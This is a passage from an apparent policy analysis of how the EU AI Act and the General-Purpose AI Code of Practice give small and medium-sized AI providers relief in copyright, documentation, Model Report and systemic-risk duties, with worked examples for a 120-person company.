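There is little evidence yet of how small companies use the rule. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released updated models since the duty to publish them began in August 2025. Enforcement was still more than six months away, so the number has probably grown since.

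Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If they cannot recover some of the information for the summary, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they may leave it out and explain the gap. Companies of any size may do this, but one with few staff may find it easier to show that searching old records would take disproportionate effort.

### The copyright policy

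EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. The copyright policy must cover these reservations in particular, and the Code's Copyright chapter turns the duty into five measures:

1. The signatory writes its policy in a single document, keeps it up to date and makes someone responsible for it.
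2. Its crawlers do not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and they avoid websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
3. Its crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may copy, and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs.
4. It takes steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and it forbids infringing uses in its terms.
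5. It names a contact for rightsholders and deals with their complaints.

The chapter allows for size in recital (d), under which "commitments in this Chapter that require proportionate measures" should be proportionate to the size of the provider, with due account of the interests of SMEs. A commitment therefore scales with size only if its own wording calls for proportionate measures.

Only one of the Code's copyright commitments clearly varies with a provider's size. Under the fourth measure, signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing outputs. A large company might check every output against an index of protected works. A ten-person company could argue that it is enough to remove duplicate passages from the training data, which makes a model less likely to memorise them, and to test a sample of outputs before release. The Code gives no examples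 of what would be enough at a given size, so each company has to judge for itself and be ready to defend its decision.

#### What the third draft allowed

An earlier draft of the Code would have made a much wider allowance. The copyright section of Peukert and Castets-Renard's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made compliance with all the commitments proportionate to providers' "size and capacities". Several commitments were also less strictly worded.

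| Subject | Third draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate websites | Reasonable efforts to exclude them | Exclude them |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts to find and respect them | Find and respect them |
| Data scraped by others | Reasonable efforts to learn whether their crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |
| Infringing outputs | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards |
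| Information about crawlers | Reasonable measures to inform rightsholders | Appropriate measures to inform rightsholders |
| Complaints | May refuse unfounded or excessive ones | Must act unless a complaint is unfounded or repeats one already answered |

Under the third draft, a small company could have argued for lighter duties on every row of the table. Under the final chapter, it can do so only for infringing outputs, and perhaps for information about crawlers if the AI Office reads "appropriate" as "proportionate". The fourth measure uses both words together, which suggests that the drafters meant different things by them.

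The change from the third draft to the final text matters most for opt-outs. Obeying robots.txt takes little work, because the format is simple and common crawling software already supports it. Other opt-outs can sit in the metadata of individual images or files, and a company has to follow which formats have become widely adopted and add support for each. The third draft would have let a small company do less of this work, but under the final text it makes the same commitment as Google.

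Removing the general allowance made sense. A photographer who has opted out loses as much when a five-person company copies her pictures as when a large one does, and copyright law has no exception for small companies. Recital 109 also excludes copyright from its allowances for size. If the Code had let small signatories respect fewer opt-outs, they could have followed it and still broken the law.

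This reason is weaker for complaints. Under the third draft, a company could refuse excessive complaints, such as repetitive ones. Under the final text, it can ignore a repeated complaint only if it has already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder. A small company that gets 500 different complaints in a month must deal with all of them. It has a "reasonable time" to do so, and a company with few staff can fairly argue that a reasonable time is longer in its case.

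The drafters dropped the Code's commitment to ask how outside suppliers had collected their scraped data. This helped small companies more than the allowance for size would have. Companies that train mainly on other people's datasets, as many small ones do, no longer have to make those enquiries to follow the Code, but they can still be liable under copyright law for what the datasets contain.

The final chapter also drops the word "capacities", which was in the third draft. Recital (d) now refers only to size and the interests of SMEs, which leaves a regulator less room to expect more from a small but well-funded company.

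The copyright chapter also has no separate performance indicators, which Article 56(5) would have scaled to each provider's size. Earlier drafts had them, but Peukert and Castets-Renard removed them in the third draft and moved some of their content into the measures.

### The two documentation duties

The other two duties in Article 53 concern information that the provider keeps on file or gives to its customers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) covers both and has no version for SMEs. It mentions proportionality only for companies that modify someone else's model, which need to document only their changes.

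The chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form that puts the information for both duties in one place. It marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (the companies that build AI systems on the model). Downstream providers learn what the model can take in and produce, which uses are allowed, and which hardware and software it needs. The authorities can also ask how the provider trained the model, where the data came from, and how much computation and energy the training used.

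Signatories, including small companies, may use their own document instead of the form, as long as it contains all the same information. Fifteen items on the form have a recommended length, from 20 words for the model's architecture to 400 for the training process. The recommended lengths total about 3,000 words and are the same for companies of every size.

This takes a few days of writing if the company kept good records during training, and much longer if nobody wrote down how the team filtered the data or why it chose one training method over another. A small company where three engineers made these decisions in conversation is more likely to lack those records, and a shorter form would not solve that.

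Some features of the chapter make compliance easier for any provider, and they probably help small ones most:

- A company that rents its chips can enter "N/A" for training energy if the cloud provider will not supply the figures it needs, though it should say what is missing.
- Figures for computation and energy need only two significant digits, and estimates are acceptable.
- The AI Office may ask only for items that it strictly needs at the time, so a provider does not have to send in the whole form when it releases a model.

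The deadlines are the same for providers of all sizes. If a customer needs more information to understand the model or to comply with the Act, the signatory must supply it within 14 days unless the circumstances are exceptional. A permanent shortage of staff is unlikely to count as exceptional. Signatories must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

The drafters could have done more for SMEs here, such as giving them 30 days to answer customers or letting them fill in some items only when the AI Office asked. Article 56(5) allows reporting commitments to be scaled to a provider's size, and handing documentation to the AI Office is arguably one. But a customer who builds a medical tool on a small company's model needs to know as much about it as a large company's customer does. The form is also fairly short, so a simpler version for SMEs would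 have helped less than a simpler Model Report.

#### The simplified forms for high-risk systems

Article 11 offers SMEs and small mid-caps a simplified documentation form, but it covers only the information in Annex IV, which is for high-risk AI systems. Documentation for general-purpose models follows Annexes XI and XII, for which the Act has no simplified form. Annex XI does allow for "the size and risk profile of the model", but this means the model's size, not the company's.

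Article 63 similarly lets SMEs with no partner or linked enterprises meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. This rule, too, applies only to high-risk systems.

A company can therefore have simplified duties for its software and full duties for the model behind it. For example, a 30-person company that trains a general-purpose model and uses it in its own recruitment software will be able to use the simplified form for the software once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. It has had to keep full documentation for the model since August 2025, unless it released the model as open source.

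### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus left all four duties unchanged. The adopted text adds a paragraph to Article 53 of the EU's civil aviation regulation, not to Article 53 of the AI Act.

It did make the template's SME rule clearer. The Commission used the term "SME" in the template without defining it, but the Act now defines it. Since the template carries out a duty under the Act, the same definition should apply.

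The Omnibus did not extend the template's lighter rule for SMEs to small mid-caps. A company with 400 employees and €100 million in turnover can use the simplified form for a high-risk system, but it must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped for a model. A growing company that scrapes 200,000 domains would go from listing 1,000 of them to listing 20,000 when it loses its SME status. Recital (d) of the Copyright chapter also mentions only SMEs, although a small mid-cap can still rely on the recital's general reference to the size of providers.

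The Commission can close this gap without new legislation because it wrote the template and has said it will revise it where experience shows a need. It could add small mid-caps to the SME rule in one sentence. The case for doing so is modest, since a company with several hundred employees can check a list of 20,000 domains more easily than a company with ten.

The Omnibus created one new form of support for some model providers. The AI Office may now set up a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop and test products under a regulator's supervision before selling them, and must give SMEs and small mid-caps priority access. The sandbox is open to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions such as medical devices. A small developer could use it to test a chatbot and get advice from the same office that supervises its model, but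 would still need the full documentation, copyright policy and summary for the underlying model.

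## What a small provider of a systemic-risk model may do differently

A small company whose model passes the systemic-risk threshold must meet the Article 55 duties as well as the four in Article 53. The most direct way to meet the Article 55 duties is to sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which sets out ten commitments and gives SMEs and small mid-caps some form of relief in three of them. A company that does not sign cannot rely on this relief.

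### The ten commitments

Each commitment consists of more specific measures, and appendices add detail. The table shows where these operative parts of the chapter treat small companies differently. It does not cover the recitals. The third column uses the categories in the chapter's glossary.

| Commitment | What the signatory does | Category | Relief for SMEs and small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|---|
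| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Writes, applies and updates its general method for managing systemic risk | Governance mitigation | None |
| 2. Risk identification | Lists the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for them | Risk assessment | None |
| 3. Risk analysis | Tests the model, estimates the risks and monitors them after release | Risk assessment | Possible AI Office support for monitoring (Measure 3.5) and for outside evaluation (Appendix 3.5) |
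| 4. Risk acceptance | Decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead | Risk assessment | None |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Builds safeguards against dangerous behaviour and misuse | Safety mitigation | None |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protects the model against theft and unauthorised access | Security mitigation | None |
| 7. Model Reports | Reports its findings on each model to the AI Office | Governance mitigation | Less detail |
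| 8. Responsibility | Decides who in the company manages and checks systemic risk | Governance mitigation | Three simpler arrangements (Measure 8.1) |
| 9. Serious incidents | Tracks and reports serious incidents | Governance mitigation | None |
| 10. Documentation and transparency | Keeps detailed records and publishes summaries where necessary | Governance mitigation | None |

Under Commitments 7 and 8, a small signatory may write less or organise itself more simply. Under Commitment 3, it may ask the AI Office for help but must do the same work as a large company.

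Elsewhere in the chapter, a small company cannot easily argue that the word "appropriate" allows for its size. Signatories promise "appropriate" safety mitigations, monitoring and resources, and the glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A filter that fails to stop dangerous requests is not appropriate in this sense, even if it is the best that a team of 30 could build.

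The four commitments on risk acceptance, safety, security and incidents therefore apply in full. A company of any size may release its model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. Its safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Its security must hold against attackers such as a group of about ten professional hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack.

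A signatory may replace a listed security measure with one that suits its organisation better, if the replacement achieves the same objective. Signatories without enough security expertise of their own need regular reviews by outside specialists, and this extra requirement is more likely to apply to a small company than a large one. The only exemption from Commitment 6 depends on how capable the model is.

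The deadlines for incident reports are also the same for everyone. If its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Other measures specify "business days", so these are presumably calendar days, and a company with only one incident manager would need someone else to cover weekends.

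#### Relief and mitigation

A company's size does not affect its safety and security mitigations, but the relief for smaller companies in Commitments 7 and 8 does lighten their governance mitigations. The glossary counts Commitments 1 and 7 to 10 as "governance mitigations". Governance affects safety in practice, because who reviews a risk assessment influences whether anyone acts on it.

The Code cites Article 56(5) of the Act as the legal basis for Commitment 7. That article directs the AI Office to let codes scale reporting commitments and performance indicators to the size of the participants. For Commitment 8, the Code cites only Article 55(1) and recital 114, which do not mention size. Measure 8.1 concerns the allocation of responsibility, which is neither a report nor a performance indicator, so its relief for smaller providers has a weaker legal basis than the shorter Model Report.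 Recital 109 could still support the relief, as could the argument that the measure merely describes more than one acceptable way to organise a company.

### Recital (h) and the missing exemption

According to recital (h) of the chapter, providers of systemic-risk models differ in "size and capacity", so SMEs and small mid-caps should have simplified ways of complying "as proportionate". For example, these companies "may be exempted from some reporting commitments", though they could still follow those commitments voluntarily.

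No commitment exempts small providers. The closest provision lets them write a less detailed Model Report, but they still have to produce the report, send it to the AI Office and keep it up to date.

The drafters may have thought of reduced detail as a partial exemption, or they may have planned a full exemption, dropped it, and left the recital unchanged. They may also have wanted the AI Office to be able to grant exemptions later, since under recital (i) the chapter is to be interpreted in accordance with the Office's guidance. This last explanation fits best with the sentence about voluntary reporting, which would be pointless if no company could ever be exempt.

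A small company would be unwise to rely on recital (h) to skip a report. The recital does not specify which commitments it covers, who grants the exemption or how to apply for it. No exemption in the Code can remove the duty to report serious incidents, because that duty comes from Article 55 of the Act, which a voluntary code cannot override.

The Model Report is a more plausible candidate for an exemption, because the Act itself does not require providers to send the regulator a report before each release. An exempt company would still need another way to show that it had assessed and mitigated the model's risks.

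### A company of 120 people writes its Model Report

Suppose a company with little revenue and 120 employees, ten of whom work on safety, is about to release its first systemic-risk model. It must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Because it is a medium-sized enterprise, and therefore an SME, it may make the report less detailed "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints".

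The permission covers the level of detail and does not mention omitting items, so the safest reading is that the report still includes every required item, though some can be shorter.

| Part of the report | What the company could shorten | What has to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model (Measure 7.1) | Its training, expected uses and the differences between versions | Which versions the report covers and how the model should behave |
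| Reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) | The account of how management took the decision | Why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, and what would make the justification fail |
| Risk assessment and mitigations (Measure 7.3) | Descriptions of test methods, risk scenarios and security measures | Test results, risk estimates with and without safeguards, and the limits of the safeguards |
| Outside reports (Measure 7.4) | Very little, since other people wrote them | Any available reports, or the reason why no outsider tested the model |
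| Changes in the risk landscape (Measure 7.5) | A few sentences may do if the company used familiar methods | Any new technique that changes the risks |

#### The part it cannot leave out

The core of the report is the justification that the risks are acceptable. A signatory may release a model only after reaching that conclusion, and the AI Office needs the reasons to check whether it was sound. The drafters asked for a "detailed" justification, which is in tension with the permission to reduce detail. A small company can probably write a shorter argument, as long as the AI Office can still follow each step.

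For cyberattacks, the company might argue that its model scored below a limit set in advance. It had decided not to release a model that could complete more than eight of 20 simulated attacks without expert help, and this one completed two in the company's tests and three in an outside evaluator's. The gap between three and eight allows for skilled attackers getting more out of the model than the testers did. The justification would no longer hold if the company gave the model new tools or if someone found a way to raise its score sharply.

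This fits on one page. A large company might make the same argument in 15 pages, with results for each version of the model and a statistical analysis of the uncertainty. But the small company could not just write that its experts had discussed the risk and found it acceptable.

Any signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and the changes in the risk landscape, which suggests that these parts matter most. For a company with ten safety staff, three extra weeks may help more than permission to write less.

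#### How much work it saves

The company saves less writing than it might seem. If it runs six evaluations for each of the four risks that every signatory must consider, it has 24 evaluations to describe. That would take 72 pages at three pages each, or 12 pages at half a page each.

However, Measure 10.1 requires every signatory to keep detailed descriptions of its model's architecture, safety mitigations, evaluations and evaluation results for at least ten years, and to give them to the AI Office on request. The measure has no exception for SMEs. The company therefore still needs most of the information in the missing 60 pages. It saves the work of turning its notes into a finished report, unless the AI Office asks for them.

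The relief saves more work on risk scenarios, security measures and plans for the next six months. For these, the company only has to keep track of its processes and main decisions, and it does not have to gather the information in one place until the AI Office asks for it.

None of this, including a shorter report, shortens the testing. The drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. If three people spend 20 business days on each of the four risks, the tests take 240 person-days.

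The company must also update the report at least every six months if the model is one of its most capable on the market, which is always true of a company with a single model. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". These exceptions apply to companies of every size.

#### "To the extent necessary"

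The wording of the relief leaves at least three things unclear.

- **The starting point.** A company can only reduce detail relative to some normal level, but it will rarely see the full reports of its competitors, which go to the AI Office. Under recital (c), the level of detail should also be proportionate to the systemic risks. A report on a less risky model can therefore be shorter whatever the company's size, and the drafters did not explain how much further an SME may go.
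- **Money.** The drafters referred to constraints of "size and capacity". If capacity includes money, a reduction may not be "necessary" for a company with few staff and €1 billion in the bank, which could pay consultants to help write the report. If the real constraint is the time of the few people who understand the tests, the money makes little difference.
- **Who decides.** The company makes the first decision and does not have to ask permission. The AI Office may disagree after the model is on the market.

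A cautious company would record which parts it had shortened and why. Measure 10.1 already requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, so this would take little extra effort. Linking each cut to a specific constraint would also help, for example that the only two people who understood a test were busy fixing a safeguard.

### The independence of the risk officer

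Commitment 8 concerns who is responsible for systemic risk inside the company. Under Measure 8.1, signatories assign four responsibilities across the people who run the company and the people who supervise them. These groups are two separate boards in some countries and different members of one board in others.

Signatories may meet this measure in their own way. The Code also lists four arrangements, and a company that follows them, as appropriate for the risks of its models, automatically counts as complying. Three of the four have a simpler version for SMEs and small mid-caps.

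| Responsibility | Standard arrangement | SMEs and small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body | One member of the supervisory board may be primarily responsible |
| Ownership, or managing the risks | Executives who run activities such as research or product development | The same |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not also run research or product development | At least one executive |
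| Assurance that the process works | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside checks as appropriate | The supervisory board periodically assesses the process itself |

The change to support and monitoring has the largest effect. A large company might give this job to a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for the core business activities that may create the risk. The sentence on small companies requires only that at least one executive does the job, and does not repeat the ban on combining roles.

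The more natural reading is that a small company may combine the roles. A strict reader could argue that the ban still applies, but then the special sentence for small companies would change nothing, because the standard arrangement already requires at least one executive.

In the company of 120, the head of research could then be responsible for training the model, managing its risks, assessing how serious they are and monitoring whether she has managed them well. If a test result fell close to the company's limit, she would decide whether the test was reliable, after her team had spent a year on the model. Even if she were honest, she might give the model the benefit of the doubt.

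The board would be the remaining check inside the company. One member oversees the process, and the board can provide assurance by approving the yearly assessment of the company's safety framework. The head of research's own staff may have written that assessment, and the company would have no internal audit team to give the board a second opinion.

The company can avoid this problem at modest cost by making the finance director or the chief lawyer the risk officer, since neither runs research. Either would probably need a safety specialist who reports to them directly. The simpler rule permits the combined role but does not recommend it. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and one indicator the drafters listed is "sufficient independence" of the staff who assess risks. Outside evaluators also provide a check, because the head of research does not control their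 results.

Small mid-caps can use the same arrangement, so it is open to companies with up to 749 employees. A company of 700 could almost certainly afford a separate risk officer. The AI Office's one argument against such a company is that following the list counts as compliance only "as appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models, so the Office could decide that combining the roles is not appropriate for an especially dangerous model.

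### Support from the AI Office

The other two allowances concern independent outside evaluators, whom signatories need both before and after a release.

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, test the model before release. Outside testing is not required for similarly safe or safer models, or when a company cannot find anyone qualified despite searching early. A public call open for 20 business days counts as an early search. With another 20 business days for the tests, the process takes at least eight weeks, plus time to agree on a contract.

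Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor how the model behaves and how people use it after release. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the evaluators must be able to see that reasoning. Signatories must publish criteria for choosing evaluators, review applications, pay for the evaluators' computing and prevent the version with the fewest safeguards from leaking.

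In both cases, SMEs and small mid-caps "may contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources". The Code does not specify what kind. A list of qualified evaluators, a standard contract or free computing time would each help a small company. But the AI Office does not have to provide anything or reply by a particular date, and the company's commitments still apply while it waits.

The Office's capacity to help was also in doubt when the Commission published the Code. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page about the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it described the Office's staff as exceptional but few, and constantly facing urgent deadlines. They supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

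Support could matter most to a company that finds a qualified evaluator but cannot afford the fee. Appendix 3.5 covers companies that "fail to appoint" an evaluator despite an early search, but the drafters did not say whether this includes failing because of the price. A company that relies on the exception must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. In the cyberattack example, the company might lower its limit from eight simulated attacks to six because nobody outside had checked its results.

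### How the drafts treated small companies

The independent experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final text, and their approach to small companies changed considerably.

#### November 2024

The first draft of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the general purpose AI* (2024) lists proportionality to risks and proportionality to the provider's size as separate guiding principles of the draft. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the principles also called for simplified compliance options for SMEs and start-ups.

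The app developers' trade group ACT asked the drafters to be more concrete by defining measures tailored to SMEs and providing templates for documentation, risk assessment and transparency. It made these requests in its answers to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office's survey on this draft.

#### December 2024

The second draft followed on 19 December, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, promised that simplified ways of compliance for SMEs "will be provided where appropriate". They also wrote several specific differences into the text:

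- SMEs with systemic-risk models were encouraged to use existing evaluations, such as open-source tests. Larger companies had to try to improve on publicly available methods as well.
- Larger companies had a target that 25% of the evaluations in a Model Report should be fully portable, meaning that other researchers could easily run them. The target for SMEs was 0%.
- In the copyright section, SMEs did not have to let rightsholders lodge complaints, and several performance indicators did not apply to them.

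Other targets were the same for companies of all sizes. For the highest level of risk, 80% of the evaluations in a Model Report had to be state of the art.

The drafters also tied the level of detail in a Model Report to the model's level of risk, but required at least enough detail for the AI Office to assess the company's methods. Commitment 7 in the final text sets no such explicit minimum for SMEs, although the AI Office could infer one from the report's purpose.

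Under one recital in this draft, detailed risk assessment was particularly important where a provider "lacks relevant expertise", so a start-up new to safety testing might have had to do more than an experienced laboratory. The final recital on proportionality to risk does not mention expertise.

#### March 2025

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 11 March 2025, removed all performance indicators and said that the final version would not contain any either. Article 56(5) lets codes scale performance indicators and reporting commitments to a provider's size, so only the reporting commitments were left to scale.

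In December, the drafters assumed that few companies would have systemic-risk models and warned that they might need several tiers of commitments if this proved wrong. In March, they wrote that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm the assumption, and they no longer mentioned the tiers.

The Code's drafters kept the principle that small companies should have simplified ways to comply. An earlier draft referred to SMEs and start-ups that have less money than the leading AI developers. The final recital (h) doesn't mention money and covers SMEs and small mid-caps in general. The earlier wording would have excluded few companies, since even a laboratory with €1 billion has far less than the largest developers. But it would have given the AI Office a clearer reason to consider a company's funds as well as its headcount.

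#### ACT's complaint

The trade group ACT | The App Association welcomed the principle in the third draft but criticised its application. It complained that the draft had no concrete tools, templates or streamlined requirements for SMEs, so smaller companies effectively had to meet the same standards as major developers.

Its main example was Measure II.4.5 of the draft, on the quality of model evaluations. According to ACT, evaluations had to meet a standard comparable to that of leading scientific journals or major machine-learning conferences. An SME without the necessary expertise or money could depart from this standard only if it notified the AI Office and negotiated an alternative. ACT objected that small companies might lack the lawyers for such negotiations, that the draft gave no examples of an acceptable alternative, and that case-by-case decisions would be unpredictable.

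Few app developers train models with close to 10^25 operations, so this measure would have directly affected few of them. ACT's point about unpredictability was still valid for the small companies that do.

The final text met ACT's requests only in part:

| What ACT asked for | What the final Safety and Security chapter contains |
|---|---|
| Clear requirements scaled to the size of the company | Three simpler arrangements in Measure 8.1, and a less detailed Model Report with no indication of how much less |
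| Templates, checklists and examples | No template for the Model Report or the safety framework, though the measures list what each must contain |
| Predictable timelines for dealing with the AI Office | An invitation to contact the Office, with no deadline for a reply |

The drafters also removed the negotiated exception for SMEs that ACT had criticised, and did not add a simpler one. Every signatory must now run evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". The final glossary defines this as accurate results that apply outside the test setting and that other researchers can reproduce, and no longer uses conferences or journals as the standard. This definition may be easier to meet than the one ACT described, but a small company that cannot meet it can no longer negotiate an alternative in advance.

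Any signatory can still argue that a cheaper method produces equal or better safety, since recital (f) recognises such methods as progress. The signatory must demonstrate this itself, which may require more expertise than following the standard method.

#### An unofficial template

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has partly filled the gap in templates with a sample safety framework based on the Code (METR, 2025, last updated 13 August 2025). It contains example wording and blank sections on matters such as risk identification, security and monitoring, and anyone may copy it freely. A company of 120 people could use it to prepare the document that Commitment 1 requires.

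METR cautions that the sample does not necessarily reflect its view of an ideal framework. The sample is written for companies of any size, and using it may not satisfy the AI Office. It covers only the company's general method, so the company would still need to write the Model Report without a template.

### Developments since July 2025

The text of the Code appears unchanged. In September 2026, the European Commission's page on it still offered the version of 10 July 2025 and listed no revision. The page linked to general guidelines and answers to common questions, but to nothing specifically about how SMEs should shorten a Model Report or ask for support. The AI Office may have advised individual companies privately.

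The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. Small signatories could use it to ask what "to the extent necessary" means, and an answer would help every company in the same position.

The chairs and vice-chairs recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and that the AI Office provide continuing guidance in the meantime. On a two-year schedule, the first review would be due in July 2027. A revision could settle whether small companies can be exempt from any reporting commitment, but the AI Office could do so sooner through guidance, because under recital (i) signatories already interpret the chapter with its guidance in mind.

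## Relief that depends on the model, not the company

The Code's allowances for SMEs spare a small company some writing and simplify its management. A company of any size can avoid more work if its model is weaker than others on the market, if it releases the model openly, or if it builds on someone else's model. These rules should suit small companies, which are usually behind the frontier, but one of the most useful rules favours companies that already have a systemic-risk model.

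The main guide to several of these rules is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A legal update on Mondaq dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025. No 2026 version appears to exist, so the update probably has the wrong year. The 2025 text is out of date on at least one point, because it still mentions the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a power the Digital Omnibus removed.

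### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train can argue that the model should not count as a systemic-risk model. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

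#### Which compute counts

A company whose model is near the threshold should first check whether the model exceeds it. The Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the company throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
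| Training that went into existing weights, if the company merges them or starts from them | Training a larger "parent" model for distillation |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a larger one. A small company could distil a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations into one trained with 4 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold, as long as the computation used to generate training data does not push the total above it. The Commission could still designate the smaller model as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact were high enough.

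Compute estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a company that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.17 × 10^25. It has to keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if it learns that it has crossed the 10^25 threshold.

#### What the company has to show

The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a company's simplest argument against a systemic-risk classification is that its model is less capable than those models.

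To contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, a company needs benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model has not finished training. The Commission also strongly advises companies to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission considers how far the model is above the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations than for one trained with 8 × 10^25.

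The comparison favours latecomers because the Commission compares a new model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, rather than with a fixed level of capability. A model that would have been among the best in 2023 could be far behind in 2026. For example, a company might show that its model solves 30% of a set of difficult programming tasks when the leading models solve 80%, with similar gaps in biology and cybersecurity. Its case would be weaker if the model matched the leaders in cybersecurity, since the Commission has not explained how it would treat a model that excels in one area.

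A company cannot avoid the classification by showing that its filters block dangerous requests, because the Commission regards such filters as a way of meeting the Article 55 duties.

#### Waiting for a decision

Providers have to estimate their compute before they start the main training run, so many notifications will come before the model exists. The provider must then forecast how capable the model will be, for instance by extrapolating from smaller versions. A provider that has trained several smaller models will have the data for this, but one training its first large model may not.

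Submitting arguments against classification does not suspend the Article 55 duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A signatory to the Safety and Security chapter must also finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. A small company may therefore have to write the framework and plan its risk assessment while it waits, and could lose much of the saving if the decision comes late. Notifying as soon as the training plan is firm gives the company the best chance of an answer before release.

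Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example because further training makes the model much more capable.

A company whose model meets the compute threshold but later falls behind has no clear way out of the systemic-risk rules. A provider whose model the Commission designated under the criteria in Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 has no such procedure for models that meet the compute threshold, and mentions only arguments submitted with the notification. A small company whose model was near the frontier in 2026 but outdated by 2028 would have to persuade the Commission informally to look at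 it again.

#### Decisions so far

The European Commission says the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025 and held technical discussions with them about compliance. The Commission does not appear to have published any decision on a contested classification or changed the threshold. It must publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets, but no official list seems to be available yet.

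A small company therefore has no precedent showing how far behind the frontier its model must be to qualify for relief. It still has good reason to try, because an attempt takes only some tests and a written argument, and success removes all the Article 55 duties.

### Similarly safe or safer models

A signatory that remains in the systemic-risk class can do less if its new model is no riskier than one already assessed. Samwald and colleagues call such a model a "similarly safe or safer model" under Appendix 2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The signatory makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model may qualify for harmful manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

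The older model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or its risks were found acceptable in a full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The signatory has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

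The Code assumes that a signatory has enough visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights.

The new model must also meet three conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the signatory does not foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than those of the reference model, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
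3. The signatory knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, such as weaker safeguards, and has no other reason to think the model riskier.

If the signatory is uncertain about the reference model or its own measurements, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

#### What the label saves

| Requirement | If the model qualifies |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Not required for that risk |
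| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | Not required |
| Published summary of the safety framework | Not required if all the signatory's models qualify |

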